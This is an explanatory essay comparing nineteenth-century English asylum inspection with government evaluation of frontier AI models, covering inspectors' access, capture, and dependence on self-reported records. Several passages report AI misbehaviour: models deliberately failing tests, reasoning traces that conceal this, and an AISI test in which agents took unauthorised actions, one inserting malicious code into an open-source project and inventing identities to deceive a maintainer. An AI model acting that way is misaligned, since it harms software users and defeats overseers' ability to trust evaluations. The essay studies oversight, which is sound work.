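# What the inspection of asylums and other places of custody shows about government evaluators of frontier AI labs

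## What are asylum inspectorates and government AI evaluators, and why compare them?

An asylum inspectorate was a public body whose members visited the institutions that held people judged insane, examined the premises and the patients, and reported on what they found. England has had one in some form since 1774. A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests frontier labs' models for abilities that could do serious harm. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called CAISI.

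Asylum inspectorates and government AI evaluators both depend on the organisations they oversee for much of what they know. An asylum's keepers controlled the keys, the records and the staff, and a lab controls its models and the records of how it trained them. Asylum inspectorates worked with this dependence for more than a century, under several different laws, and left a long written record of how it went.

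### Asylums and the reasons for inspecting them

An asylum was a custodial institution, a place people are not free to leave, like a prison or a detention centre. *250 Years Since the 1774 Madhouses Act Gained Royal Assent* (Cleaver, 2024) traces private asylums in England, or "madhouses", to the early 1600s. They were private residences whose proprietors were paid to detain people, often with no doctor involved. Once the law required them to have a licence, they became known as licensed houses. *Institutional Questions* (1899), a magazine's legal column, defined these as private asylums that individuals kept at their own risk and for their own profit.

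An Act of 1808 let county magistrates build public asylums out of local rates, mostly for poor patients, and an Act of 1845 required them to. These county asylums competed with private houses for decades. Murphy, in *The administration of insanity in England 1800 to 1870*, shows that the east London parishes, which paid for their own poor, chose between asylums mainly on cost, and that local scandals made little difference to how many patients they sent to private houses. Because the patients weren't the ones paying, competition did little to discourage bad treatment.

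Parliament first worried, though, about sane people being locked up by mistake or malice. In 1762 a Mrs Hawley vanished after dining with a friend in London. The friend suspected the family and asked the High Court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a detained person before a judge. The court at first refused because the friend was not a relative, then sent a doctor to the madhouse. He was not let in, but he spoke to Mrs Hawley through a window, and the court granted the writ. By Cleaver's account, a Commons committee found in 1763 that the madhouse had taken her in solely on her husband's word, and the proprietor freely admitted that he had not taken in one insane person in over six years. Parliament passed a law in 1774.

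### The inspectorates from 1774 to 1890

The Madhouses Act of 1774 required every private madhouse to hold a licence and accept inspection. In and around London, five commissioners chosen each year from the College of Physicians licensed and inspected the houses. Elsewhere, according to *Remarks on a Bill for Repealing the Act Relative to Lunatics* (1814), county magistrates granted the licences and appointed two magistrates and a physician to inspect. The magistrates who inspected, known as visiting magistrates, remained part of the system throughout the following century.

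The London commissioners had almost no power to act on what they saw. They could report anything that deserved censure to the College, which had no power to punish anyone and hung the report on its premises for whoever asked to read it. According to *On the Condition of Lunacy in England* (1848), they also could not free a patient who had recovered, remove restraints, change the food or compel proper medical care. The Act's rules on certifying patients did not cover paupers, who were most of the residents. In 1815 another parliamentary committee concluded that licences had become a formality and that the inspections were superficial.

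An Act of 1828 replaced the College's commissioners with the Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy. According to Mellett's *Bureaucracy and Mental Illness* (1981), there were fifteen: five magistrates, five private gentlemen and five physicians. The Act allowed them to license houses "if they should think fit", which gave inspectors the power to refuse a licence for the first time. Their powers were limited to London until 1842, when Parliament extended their powers of inspection to the whole country.

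The resulting national survey of 1844 found that twenty-one counties in England and Wales had no asylum, public or private, and that provincial magistrates had almost stopped licensing and visiting asylums. An unsigned review of the survey in a medical journal, *Report of the Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy to the Lord Chancellor* (1845), names eleven asylums that the Commissioners condemned almost without qualification. The one at Haverfordwest was an old jail. Eighteen patients shared two dark day-rooms and a single table, and the visitors found a naked woman fastened to a chair in a cell. The review also reports that houses at Bethnal Green in London, once among the worst, had come to rank with the best after years of visits. It criticizes the survey for not properly covering the workhouses, which held more than nine thousand insane paupers.

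Parliament responded in 1845 with two Acts. One made county asylums compulsory. The other created a permanent national inspectorate, the Commissioners in Lunacy, also called the Lunacy Commission. It had six salaried members, three physicians and three lawyers, and up to five honorary members. Its chairman was Lord Ashley, later Earl of Shaftesbury, who had chaired the Metropolitan Commissioners. In its first year it had 949 institutions to inspect, including workhouses and gaols.

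The consolidating Act of 1890 addressed the problem of Mrs Hawley again. Until then, a relative's order and two medical certificates had been enough to confine a private patient. Now a magistrate had to make the order, the patient could ask to see that magistrate, a Commissioner had to visit soon after admission, and the order lapsed unless the asylum's physician certified the patient again at intervals (Clouston, *Modern Medico-Psychology and Psychiatry*, 1894). The number of private asylums fell from 82 in 1889 to 54 in 1930, which *How did mental health become so biomedical* (2020) attributes to the Act.

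### AISI and CAISSI

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On its website, AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says it has over 100 technical staff.

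The American body has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), between late June 2026, when Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) still used the old name, and 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one. Its subject is still AI, since the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its general term for artificial intelligence, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’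 means for the Pentagon* (2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The best-known work of both bodies is pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release. AISI explained its approach while it still had its first name, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its testers looked for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, for effects on individuals and society, for the ability to act without human oversight, and for weaknesses in the safeguards that should make a model refuse dangerous requests. They used four main methods:

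- Automated question sets, which a second AI model grades against a marking scheme that experts have written.
- Agent tests, in which the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden string of text in a target computer system.
- Red teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and try to get harmful help out of it or defeat its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

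AISI planned to apply these in tiers. A light, automated round would take one to two weeks, including the write-up. Worrying or surprising results would lead to a standard round, which would include manual work and take another week or two, and then, if necessary, to an intensive round of several weeks. AISI called this plan a pilot and an ideal. It also conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out a model's full abilities. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers did not find it in the time they had.

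Neither body is a regulator. A regulator sets binding rules, can demand information and can penalise those who break the rules. The Associated Press report contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. AISI thought the science was too young for evaluations even to certify that a model is safe. According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's remit consists of guidelines, voluntary standards and evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers.

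### How far the two cases match

Much of the comparison depends on how an overseer gets access. The Commissioners in Lunacy had access by right, which the institutions they inspected had to give by law. AI evaluators mostly work with access by consent, which labs give voluntarily and can withdraw. The table lists the other roles and marks where the match is poor.

| Role | Asylum inspection (Commissioners in Lunacy, from 1845) | Government AI evaluation (AISI and CAISSI, 2026) | Fit |
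|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Six salaried physicians and lawyers, with a few honorary members | A research directorate (AISI) and a small centre in a standards agency (CAISSI) | Fair |
| Inspected | Private proprietors and public authorities running hundreds of institutions | A small number of private companies | Fair for licensed houses, POOR for county asylums |
| Inmates | Patients, whom inspection existed to protect | The model, which evaluators test as a possible source of harm | POOR |
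| Outside public | Relatives, ratepayers, and sane people at risk of confinement | Everyone a dangerous model could hurt, whom evaluation exists to protect | POOR |
| Source of access | Right, under an Act of Parliament | Consent, under voluntary agreements | POOR |
| Source of expertise | The bar, and for many of the doctors, the asylums themselves | Universities, and the labs themselves | Good |
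| Power to act | Could refuse licences in London, release some patients and report to government | Can report to labs and government, and sometimes to the public | POOR |

The most serious mismatch is in the rows on inmates and the outside public. Asylum inspection was meant to protect patients, while AI evaluation is mainly meant to protect the public, including people who may never have used the model. Murphy describes parish officials, doctors and magistrates in east London all arguing over patients in terms of how dangerous they were, so asylums also served to protect the public. The Hawley case, too, alarmed people who were still at liberty. But the inspectors' task was to check that patients were lawfully held and decently kept. Patients therefore had a reason to want the visit to succeed, and could in principle tell the inspector what happened on other days.

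An AI evaluator can't count on the model for this kind of help. AISI noted a concern that AI systems might in future be manipulated into failing particular tests, which would hide what they can do. Asylum inspectors had to allow for concealment by the keeper, but their experience doesn't cover the possibility that the model being tested may also give a false picture.

The differences in access and power need to be handled differently, because the older inspectors had more of both than AI evaluators do. Where the Commissioners failed because they had too little power, evaluators with even less should expect the same trouble. A legal right of entry would not be enough to protect AI evaluators from the failures the Commissioners had despite holding that right.

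County asylums are also a weaker guide than licensed houses, because they belonged to local government and their managers had no profits to protect. A licensed house was a business that depended on its reputation and fees, so its proprietor, like a lab, could lose money from a bad report.

### Three forms of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The term also covers bodies that are not regulators, such as AISI. Capture does not require bribery, and it can happen in at least three ways.

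One is that the overseer depends on the organization it oversees for access. An overseer that enters by consent has a reason to avoid findings that would make the organization less willing to admit it next time. AISI tells potential recruits that they will have "priority access to top models". If the labs supply that access voluntarily, they can also limit it, and AISI's staff can be aware of this without anyone making a threat.

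Dependence on an industry for staff and expertise takes effect more slowly. When people learn how an industry works mainly by working in it, competent inspectors will tend to come from it and may hope to return. Seven of the sixteen medical Commissioners whom Mellett traces between 1845 and 1900 had been superintendents, the doctors in charge of county asylums. AISI mentions senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its recruiting page. Hiring from the industry makes an inspectorate more competent but may also make it less independent, and the figures alone don't show which effect is larger.

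The last route is a shared outlook, in which overseer and overseen come to see the work the same way, so the overseer no longer notices what an outsider would object to. Mellett finds signs of it in the early reports of the Metropolitan Commissioners, who praised the "most ready attention" that proprietors gave to their suggestions. He thinks this self-satisfied tone is hard to reconcile with the survey of 1844. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since the early reports dealt with London and the survey with the whole country, and the improvement at Bethnal Green suggests that some of the satisfaction was justified. CAISI's closeness to industry is partly official policy. NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and also assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

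Capture is easy to confuse with weakness. The College's commissioners of 1774 may have been entirely independent of the madhouse trade, but that would have made little difference because nothing followed from their reports. Capture also differs from political control, although the two can overlap. CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre might mute its findings in deference to the tech industry, while others argued that the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

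### What a historical comparison can do

A historical case can show, step by step, how oversight fails in an institution that people meant to work. The 1774 system had licences, inspectors and written reports, but it lasted for more than fifty years with hardly any way to correct an abuse. Anyone looking at a new evaluator can therefore ask who has to do what when it finds something wrong. The history can also reveal failures that nobody would think to look for in advance, such as a national survey that largely missed the workhouses.

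The comparison cannot give probabilities. Estimating how often inspectorates fail would require many of them, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and an agreed measure of failure. The English asylum inspectorates form a single series, in which each after the first developed from an earlier one, and much of the surviving evidence about them was produced by scandals.

Historians disagree about the outcome even in this single case, the Lunacy Commission, and Murphy collects their verdicts. Hervey judged it effective in Kent in its early years, within a narrow remit. Bartlett found it conciliatory and weak in the East Midlands, while Forsythe, Melling and Adair found it "authoritative and successful" in Devon. Mellett thought its remit was too tight for it to do much anywhere. Murphy thinks the answer depends on which part of the Commission's work is being judged. On local visits, a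 Commissioner's influence depended entirely on personality, negotiating skill and persistence, but in central government Shaftesbury's standing gave the Commission a say in policy for twenty-five years.

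## What did asylum inspectors have a right to see, and what did they see?

The Commissioners in Lunacy often had to persuade people to act on their advice, but not to let them in. English law had given asylum inspectors a right of entry since 1774, and later Acts enlarged it. AI evaluators have no such right. It helped asylum inspectors a good deal, and the national survey of 1844 would hardly have been possible without it. But once inside, inspectors still depended on keepers, superintendents and workhouse masters to tell them who lived there, how the staff treated the residents and what had happened since the last visit.

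### The College's commissioners

On 11 May 1815 a Commons committee questioned Richard Powell, a physician who had been secretary to the College of Physicians' commissioners since 1808. A medical journal printed his answers in its column of extracts, *Collectanea Medica* (1816). The commissioners visited every private madhouse within seven miles of London at least once a year, looked over the rooms, and soon returned to any house they thought badly run. Powell knew of no keeper who had refused them entry. According to *On the Condition of Lunacy in England*, they could punish a keeper only for such a refusal.

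The commissioners did not look into treatment. Powell said they often asked which doctor attended a patient, but not whether the medicine was right. All five were physicians, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain this.

The commissioners also did little to check whether patients were lawfully confined. Every private patient needed a medical certificate, and keepers produced these on a file where the papers of present and former patients were mixed together. The commissioners compared a few with their own register. Powell told the committee, "From finding three or four so, we rather infer that the whole are so." He agreed that keepers could easily arrange the files to match the people in the house, but the commissioners had no power to make them do it. The register was little help because it recorded only admissions, so patients who had died or gone home stayed on it.

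There was no register of paupers, whom the Act's rules on certificates did not cover. Powell said, "We ask the keeper how many patients there are." He wrote down the names the keeper gave him, and the commissioners thought they had done well if they came within a few of the right number.

Outside London, Powell's office learned of a house only when its keeper reported admitting a patient, so a keeper who never reported was harder to find than one who sometimes failed to. In November 1812 the visitors for Wiltshire sent in that county's first report for many years, on a licensed house with 23 inmates. Eight were paupers, and the keeper had reported none of the other fifteen.

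The commissioners knew the layout of each house only from repeated visits, so they wanted Parliament to make every keeper hand over a plan of the house and its rooms. Evidence about the York asylum, a public hospital outside the Act, suggests they were right to want plans. An inquiry there found concealed rooms, soaked in filth, where patients slept without even the asylum's own governors knowing.

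Powell thought that the visits had done "an immensity of good" and that the commissioners needed more power. Both opinions suited the body he worked for. His account of the certificates and the pauper lists is better evidence, because it reflected badly on the commissioners.

### The survey of 1844

The Metropolitan Commissioners, who took over in 1828, had better information. Keepers now had to report every admission, removal and death, for paupers as well as private patients, and concealing a patient became a criminal offence. From 1842 the Commissioners could also work outside London, and they visited asylums that had never been seen by an outsider able to compare them with others.

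The Commissioners condemned eleven asylums. The 1845 review of their survey, *Report of the Metropolitan Commissioners in Lunacy to the Lord Chancellor*, ranks the one at Plympton in Devon as the worst of these "for filth and inhumanity". Seventeen patients there shared a room seventeen feet by twelve, with seats for ten and no table. The staff chained twenty-one patients to their beds at night. Some of the women's cells had no windows, and the Commissioners needed a lantern to inspect them in the daytime. Parishes paid the proprietor half a guinea a week for each pauper.

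The Commissioners also saw a pattern because they visited many houses. At Plympton, Derby, Lainston and several other places, the proprietor had taken over a gentleman's mansion, lived in it with his family and his richer patients, and put the paupers in the stables and outbuildings. The reviewer explained that this was profitable because the paupers ate what the rich patients left, and their fees kept coming in when the number of private patients fell. A magistrate who visited only one such house might have blamed a bad proprietor without realising that this was a common way to run the business. Licensed houses also charged parishes nearly eighteen pence a week more for each pauper than county asylums spent.

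One case in the survey suggests that access achieves little without competence. On 5 December 1842 the Commissioners visited the asylum at West Auckland, in County Durham. They found 29 patients in two cheerless rooms, with one small yard that the men and women had to use in turn. Five of the men were in leg-locks although they were calm, and two of them also wore handcuffs and fetters. The Commissioners judged the place entirely unfit for the insane. Two visiting magistrates arrived later the same day, noted that the Commissioners had just left, and wrote, "We found everything in good order." Both parties had a right to be there and saw the same rooms. The magistrates either did not know what to look for or did not think that what they saw was wrong.

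Elsewhere, the Commissioners found two asylums that magistrates had not visited for a year and one they had not visited for two and a half years.

They also went somewhat beyond their powers of entry. The Act of 1842 did not cover workhouses, which housed the destitute, but the Commissioners called at some on their route and got the Lord Chancellor's permission to visit others. The Poor Law Commissioners, who ran the workhouse system from London, believed that most of the insane people in workhouses were harmless "idiots", the period's word for people with severe intellectual disabilities from birth. At Redruth in Cornwall, only six of the 41 insane inmates fitted that description, and several of the others were violent. At Leicester, 12 out of 30 were dangerous. These were only a few workhouses, not chosen at random, but the visits showed that the Poor Law Commissioners did not know who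 was in their workhouses.

The Commissioners did less well at inspecting medical treatment. They made careful inquiries but, according to the review, often had difficulty "getting at the truth".

### The powers of 1845

The Lunatics Act of 1845 gave the new Commissioners in Lunacy most of what Powell had lacked. They could:

- Enter every county asylum, hospital and licensed house, and every gaol with insane prisoners, inspect every part of it and see every patient. The minimum was one visit a year to asylums, hospitals and gaols, two to licensed houses in the provinces and four to those in London.
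- Visit by night.
- Read the registers and case books that hospitals and licensed houses had to keep, and write their own findings in them. One was a weekly journal that named every patient under restraint or in seclusion and the means the staff had used.
- Receive notice of every admission, discharge, removal, escape and death, with the papers that authorised each confinement.
- Interview patients, in private if they thought fit.
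- Visit workhouses and speak to the insane inmates, though there they could only inspect and report.

Ireland's law of the same year, the *Central Criminal Lunatic Asylum (Ireland) Act, 1845*, was more modest. It let the government appoint one or two inspectors for the whole country. The text in the Irish Statute Book requires at least one visit a year to every asylum, gaol and workhouse with insane inmates, at whatever hours "of the day" the inspectors chose. They also had to ask about specific matters, including coercion, diet, and the number of attendants for each class of patient.

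Scotland's Act of 1857 was stronger. According to *New Scotch Lunacy Law* (1857), a journal's abstract of the Act, two paid Commissioners had to visit every asylum at least twice a year and could come by day or night. Everyone connected with the management had "to disclose all particulars" to them. Such a duty goes further than a right of entry because it puts staff at fault if they keep quiet about something the inspector did not think to ask about. With the agreement of the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief law officer, the Scottish board could also summon witnesses to give evidence on oath, and anyone who stayed away risked a fine of up to £30.

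### Six inspectors and 949 institutions

Parliament provided few people to use the English powers. The Act required a physician and a barrister to visit together, so the six salaried Commissioners made three pairs, and the 949 institutions of the first year came to about 316 per pair. Most of the institutions were workhouses. A medical journal's review of the Commissioners' next report, *Further Report of the Commissioners in Lunacy to the Lord Chancellor* (1847), gives 596 workhouses with insane inmates at the start of 1847, compared with 177 county asylums, hospitals and licensed houses.

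Mellett gives 409 asylum inspections, 17,749 patients examined and 10,776 miles travelled for the first eighteen months, and treats these as totals for all six inspectors. But the 1847 review quotes the Commissioners as saying that the legal and medical members "have each, upon an average," visited 409 asylums and other places. The Commissioners' version is more likely to be right, because Mellett himself counts 492 workhouse visits in the same period, which is more than his total for all visits.

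On either reading, the average visit covered 43 patients and required 26 miles of travel. If the inspectors had spent eight hours at every place and only talked to patients, they would have had eleven minutes for each one. But they also had to look at the rooms, bedding and food, read the books and write their report.

The two readings differ more on how hard the inspectors worked. If the figures are averages per person, each Commissioner went to more than five places and saw about 228 patients every week for a year and a half, while also helping to run a board that met 107 times. On that reading, if the Commissioners always travelled in pairs, the pairs saw patients about 53,000 times in total. That is an average of about two times for each of the 26,516 insane people the Commissioners knew of at the start of 1847.

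That average covers institutions of very different sizes. Some workhouses had one insane inmate, while Hanwell, the county asylum for Middlesex, had 984 patients in March 1844. Seeing each of Hanwell's patients for one minute would have taken more than sixteen hours. Mellett says that inspectors had very little contact with individuals in public asylums and seldom saw the patients who worked on the farms. In 1886 two Commissioners visited the asylum at Lancaster, which they called "a vast pile of buildings". They wrote that the case books gave some evidence of proper attention to individuals, "as far as we had time to examine them".

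The inspectors could investigate an asylum more thoroughly when they chose, but there were so few of them that every such investigation delayed routine visits elsewhere. One special inquiry, into Haydock Lodge asylum in Lancashire, took four Commissioners eighteen days, before they began writing the reports.

Asylums, hospitals and licensed houses held about 13,000 patients at the start of 1847 and 26,200 at the start of 1862, but the inspectorate still had six salaried Commissioners. This was partly the Commissioners' own choice. Shaftesbury, the chairman, did not want a larger board because the small one worked "with the utmost harmony".

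### What a visit could show

Visits worked best for checking things that were there every day. In cold weather the Commissioners had the covers pulled back on many beds to see how much bedding patients had and whether it was clean. Chains, windows and baths were just as easy to check. *On the Condition of Lunacy in England* describes the change at one large asylum whose licence the Metropolitan Commissioners had once considered ending. The asylum had formerly kept seventy patients in irons and had three nurses for 154 patients. By 1847 it had one or two patients under restraint, sometimes none, and one attendant for every fifteen patients. The owner had spent over £22,000 on rebuilding and improvements since 1828.

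The Commissioners credited inspection for improvements like this one, but they were not neutral judges. Medical opinion had also turned against chains in these years, and this asylum had an able doctor and an owner willing to spend money. Still, the Commissioners had recommended many of the changes in writing before the owner made them, so inspection probably deserves a fair share of the credit.

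Visits were much worse at catching brief events. *The State of Lunacy in Great Britain* (1862), a journal's summary of the Commissioners' sixteenth report, says that most asylums were in excellent condition and that only one licensed house was thoroughly unsatisfactory. The same report covers a patient at Hanwell who died from an attendant's brutality, a second who had probably died in a similar way, and a patient murdered by another at Colney Hatch, the other large Middlesex asylum. A yearly visit was very unlikely to coincide with an assault. To learn about one, the inspectors needed an injury that was still visible, an honest entry in the books, or someone willing to tell them. They did not always believe patients who complained.

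### Visits that the asylum expected

The Commissioners knew that an inspector can learn from a visit what happens on other days only if the staff don't know when it is coming. They argued in their 1847 report that visits should be unlimited in number and "uncertain in point of time", so that every proprietor would always be expecting one. They were sure that without such visits most of the abuses Parliament had uncovered between 1815 and 1827 would soon return.

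Night visits were the Commissioners' best means of surprise, but Mellett finds that they used the power to make them only once in their first year. Many of the worst practices recorded in the 1844 survey, such as chaining patients to their beds, took place at night, and a daytime visitor could learn of them only from the fittings or from what people said. The law never extended the power to workhouses. The *Lunacy Act, 1890* still had Commissioners visit them at such hours "in the day" as they thought fit.

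James Wilkes, one of the medical Commissioners, told a parliamentary committee in 1877 that asylums were bound to hear of an inspection in advance wherever several stood in the same district. He gave the example of a licensed house in South Wales, where the superintendent cheerfully told the Commissioners that an attendant had seen them get off the train at Neath and had alerted the house, giving it time to get ready. This is one anecdote, and nobody counted how often asylums got such warnings. But Wilkes was describing a weakness in his own inspectorate, and his explanation would apply to any district where two inspectors toured the asylums one after another.

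Long gaps also made visits less of a threat, because once the inspectors had left, staff could be fairly confident that they would not be back for a long time. The Commissioners inspected Prestwich Asylum in Lancashire on 5 March 1875 and did not return until 29 September 1876, nearly nineteen months later, although the law required a visit every year. The workhouse at Ashton-under-Lyne had visits in 1849, 1852 and 1856.

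Parliament tried to help with an amending Act in 1862. It allowed visits to any licensed house at any time and let a Commissioner visit asylums and gaols alone. It also added two visits a year to each licensed house in London, and the same six people had to make these extra visits.

### Lists and records made by the inspected

Inspectors depended most on staff in the workhouses. An inspector asked the workhouse master to point out everyone the master considered insane, wrote down their names, and spoke to them. If the master left someone out, the inspector had no particular reason to look for them.

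Workhouse masters had reasons to leave insane inmates off the list they gave a Commissioner. A pauper cost about eight shillings a week in an asylum and three in a workhouse, and the local guardians who employed the master had to pay. A Commissioner who saw a curable patient would probably recommend an asylum. Mellett reports that masters often gave way to the guardians, kept no separate list of the insane, and named people from memory or made up the list on the spot. They also tended to omit insane inmates who were useful workers. The missing people were therefore the ones the workhouse most wanted to keep. An AI evaluator who relied on a lab's own list of its models and incidents would likewise have to ask what was missing and whether the lab had a reason to omit it.

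The Commissioners knew the lists were incomplete. Parish officers had reported 9,159 insane paupers in workhouses and similar places, and the Commissioners added 3,053 for those left out. The addition is exactly a third of the reported figure, so it was a rule of thumb, and nobody had counted the missing people.

Patients who lived alone in a private house with a paid carer were even harder to find. The law required carers to report them, but after eighteen months the Commissioners knew of only about two hundred in the whole country and suspected many carers of deliberately avoiding the Act. They did not always follow up the cases they heard about. A quack named Quail, who often pestered their office, told them that he was keeping a feeble-minded woman for payment. Nobody checked until about a year after Quail first appeared, when an independent doctor reported that he was ill-treating her.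 According to Mellett, the Commissioners then implied in their annual report that they had known nothing about it beforehand.

In their first year the Commissioners wrote to every hospital known to receive insane patients and required it to register. Guy's Hospital in London declined. It replied that its insane patients were incurable and so not under medical treatment, that no doctor was in charge of them who could apply, and that the Act did not cover its wards. The Commissioners' solicitors repeatedly appealed to the hospital's treasurer and got the same answer. Although the law was on their side, the Commissioners settled the matter only by persuading the hospital's president, who was a judge, to intervene. Guy's then drew up regulations and appointed a medical superintendent for these patients.

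Even when institutions cooperated, they produced the evidence about themselves. The last part of the Commissioners' 1847 report described how English asylums treated insanity, based on a list of questions sent to the superintendents. More than fifty replied, and almost all opposed general bleeding, a treatment many doctors outside the asylums still used. The replies were valuable as a survey of expert opinion, but they showed the Commissioners only what superintendents believed and were willing to write down, which could differ from what happened on the wards.

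From the 1860s the Commissioners also published large statistical tables, compiled from the unpaid work of asylum doctors. By 1879 the annual report had 303 pages of statistical appendices. John Bucknill, a leading asylum doctor, complained that the medical spirit of the early reports had "drowned in the flood of official duty". The Commissioners said they would draw only the plainest conclusions from the figures. The accuracy of the figures also depended on the asylums' own record-keeping. Some superintendents had not kept the case books the law required until the Commissioners sent them a stern circular in January 1846.

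Inspectors could also find failings in an institution's records when they had time to read them closely. At the Lincoln asylum, a charity whose governors inspected it themselves, three physicians took turns running the wards for a month each. The Commissioners read the physicians' journal and found that on 30 August one doctor had ordered daily porter, a dark beer, for sixteen patients. Two days later his successor stopped it for twelve of them. The entries, which the doctors had written for their own use, showed that a patient's treatment depended on which physician was on duty that month.

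The survey of 1844 had praised the same asylum almost without reservation. Three years later the Commissioners criticised its diet, its frequent accidents, its poor separation of the sexes and its practice of letting in sightseers, 311 in one month. The inspectors may have missed these problems the first time because they were touring the whole country, whereas the later criticisms came from a special investigation. But the asylum may also have got worse in the meantime, and part of the quarrel was a medical disagreement about beer and opiates.

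### The dispute over fees in 1856

Early in 1856 the Commissioners sent a circular to every private asylum, asking the proprietor to keep a list of patients, with the exact amount paid for each, ready for their next visit. Proprietors had not been showing them this kind of record.

An inspector on the wards could see what a patient ate and where she slept, but he would have needed the list to learn whether her family was paying for something much better. The list would also have shown him how much the proprietor stood to lose by declaring her well.

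The proprietors formed a "Private Committee" and took the question to the Solicitor-General, Sir Richard Bethell, one of the government's own law officers. According to *The "Private Lunacy Committee" and the Commissioners in Lunacy* (1856), a journal's comment on the affair, he gave a clear opinion that the Commissioners had exceeded their authority under the Act. He advised the proprietors to protest respectfully and, for now, leave the matter with the Commissioners.

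The journal's editor sided with the proprietors, though he said he knew none of the committee's members. He accepted that the Commissioners should be able to check, "in certain cases", whether a proprietor was spending enough on a patient's care, but he objected to a demand that every proprietor open his accounts, which he called "Un-English and inquisitorial". A proprietor against whom nobody had complained might reasonably ask why officials needed to know his income. But if the power had been limited to suspicious cases, the Commissioners would have had to suspect a house before they could see its fees, and the fees were part of what might have made them suspicious.

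Another dispute over the Commissioners' powers ended in their favour. They had taken it upon themselves to check new patients' medical certificates and require corrections, and in 1858 Bucknill's journal objected that no Act gave them this authority. The Act of 1862 did so, and let them order a patient's discharge if nobody corrected a defective certificate within fourteen days of notice. Parliament also gave them the right to inspect a new house before magistrates licensed it, and allowed any two of them to examine witnesses on oath. *The State of Lunacy in Great Britain* lists the chief provisions, and a right to know what patients paid is not among them.

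## Who decides what government evaluators of AI may test?

A British or American evaluator can test only what a lab chooses to show it. The law is different in the European Union, where officials have had the power to demand access to models since August 2026. A lab can grant one kind of access and withhold another, so how much a refusal matters depends on what the evaluator wanted to see.

### Kinds of access

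The simplest kind of access is the ability to send queries to a finished model running on the lab's computers. The evaluator can send thousands of them. The answers show what a member of the public could get out of the model, and how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. They are a poor guide to what the model could do without those safeguards, because when it refuses to help with a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to refuse. The lab can usually read the queries too, which is a problem for a government whose questions about weapons may be secret. CAISI therefore planned to test some models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

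Labs train their models to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. For an evaluator, a lab can switch off the classifiers or supply a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse. Nextgov reports that CAISI wants models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a version gives a better estimate of what a criminal could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. It shows little about how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so an evaluator also needs the version with safeguards in place.

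AISI ran tests of this sort between 25 and 28 July 2026, with internet access on and the labs' cyber classifiers off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false online identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm. It might never have seen this behaviour with the classifiers on, but the test conditions were so unlike ordinary commercial use that the results are weak evidence of how often customers would encounter it.

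Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Labs often show customers only a summary of this reasoning trace, or none of it. An evaluator with the full trace can sometimes find out why a model failed a test, such as whether it misunderstood the task or recognised the test and deliberately did badly. The trace is a little like the physicians' journal at the Lincoln asylum, which was useful to the Commissioners in Lunacy because the doctors had written it for their own work. But a trace is less reliable, because it can omit something that influenced the answer, and it loses much of its value as evidence if the lab has trained the model to produce acceptable-looking traces.

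The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them has the model. An evaluator with a copy can:

- run it on its own computers, where the lab can't see the questions;
- train it a little further, to find out how easily the safeguards come off;
- study the activity inside the model while it works;
- keep testing after the lab has lost interest or changed its mind.

An evaluator can't learn from the weights how the lab trained the model, and researchers can so far interpret only part of a model's internal activity. Labs also have a good reason to refuse to share the weights, since every extra copy could be stolen. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.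 A lab can compromise by keeping the weights and running the evaluator's experiments itself, but the evaluator then has to trust the lab to run them properly.

Training records cover the data, the tasks and rewards, the tests run during training and the problems that staff noticed. They could show that an evaluator's test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the score, or that staff saw dangerous behaviour in an earlier version and trained the model until the behaviour stopped appearing in tests. Querying the finished model would not reliably uncover either. But the lab decides what to record, and there is far too much for an outsider to read. An evaluator would have to take samples and choose them better than the College's commissioners did when they looked at three or four certificates and assumed the rest were in order.

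Labs use new models for their own programming and research before release, and may never release some of them. Pre-deployment evaluation starts from a planned release, so evaluators may never test a model that the lab keeps to itself. Access to these models would give an evaluator the earliest view of new abilities, and could show how a model behaves when it works on the lab's real systems, which an outside test can only imitate. But to ask for access, the evaluator must know that the model exists. Workhouse inspectors had the same difficulty with inmates whom the master left off his list.

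### How much time the evaluator gets

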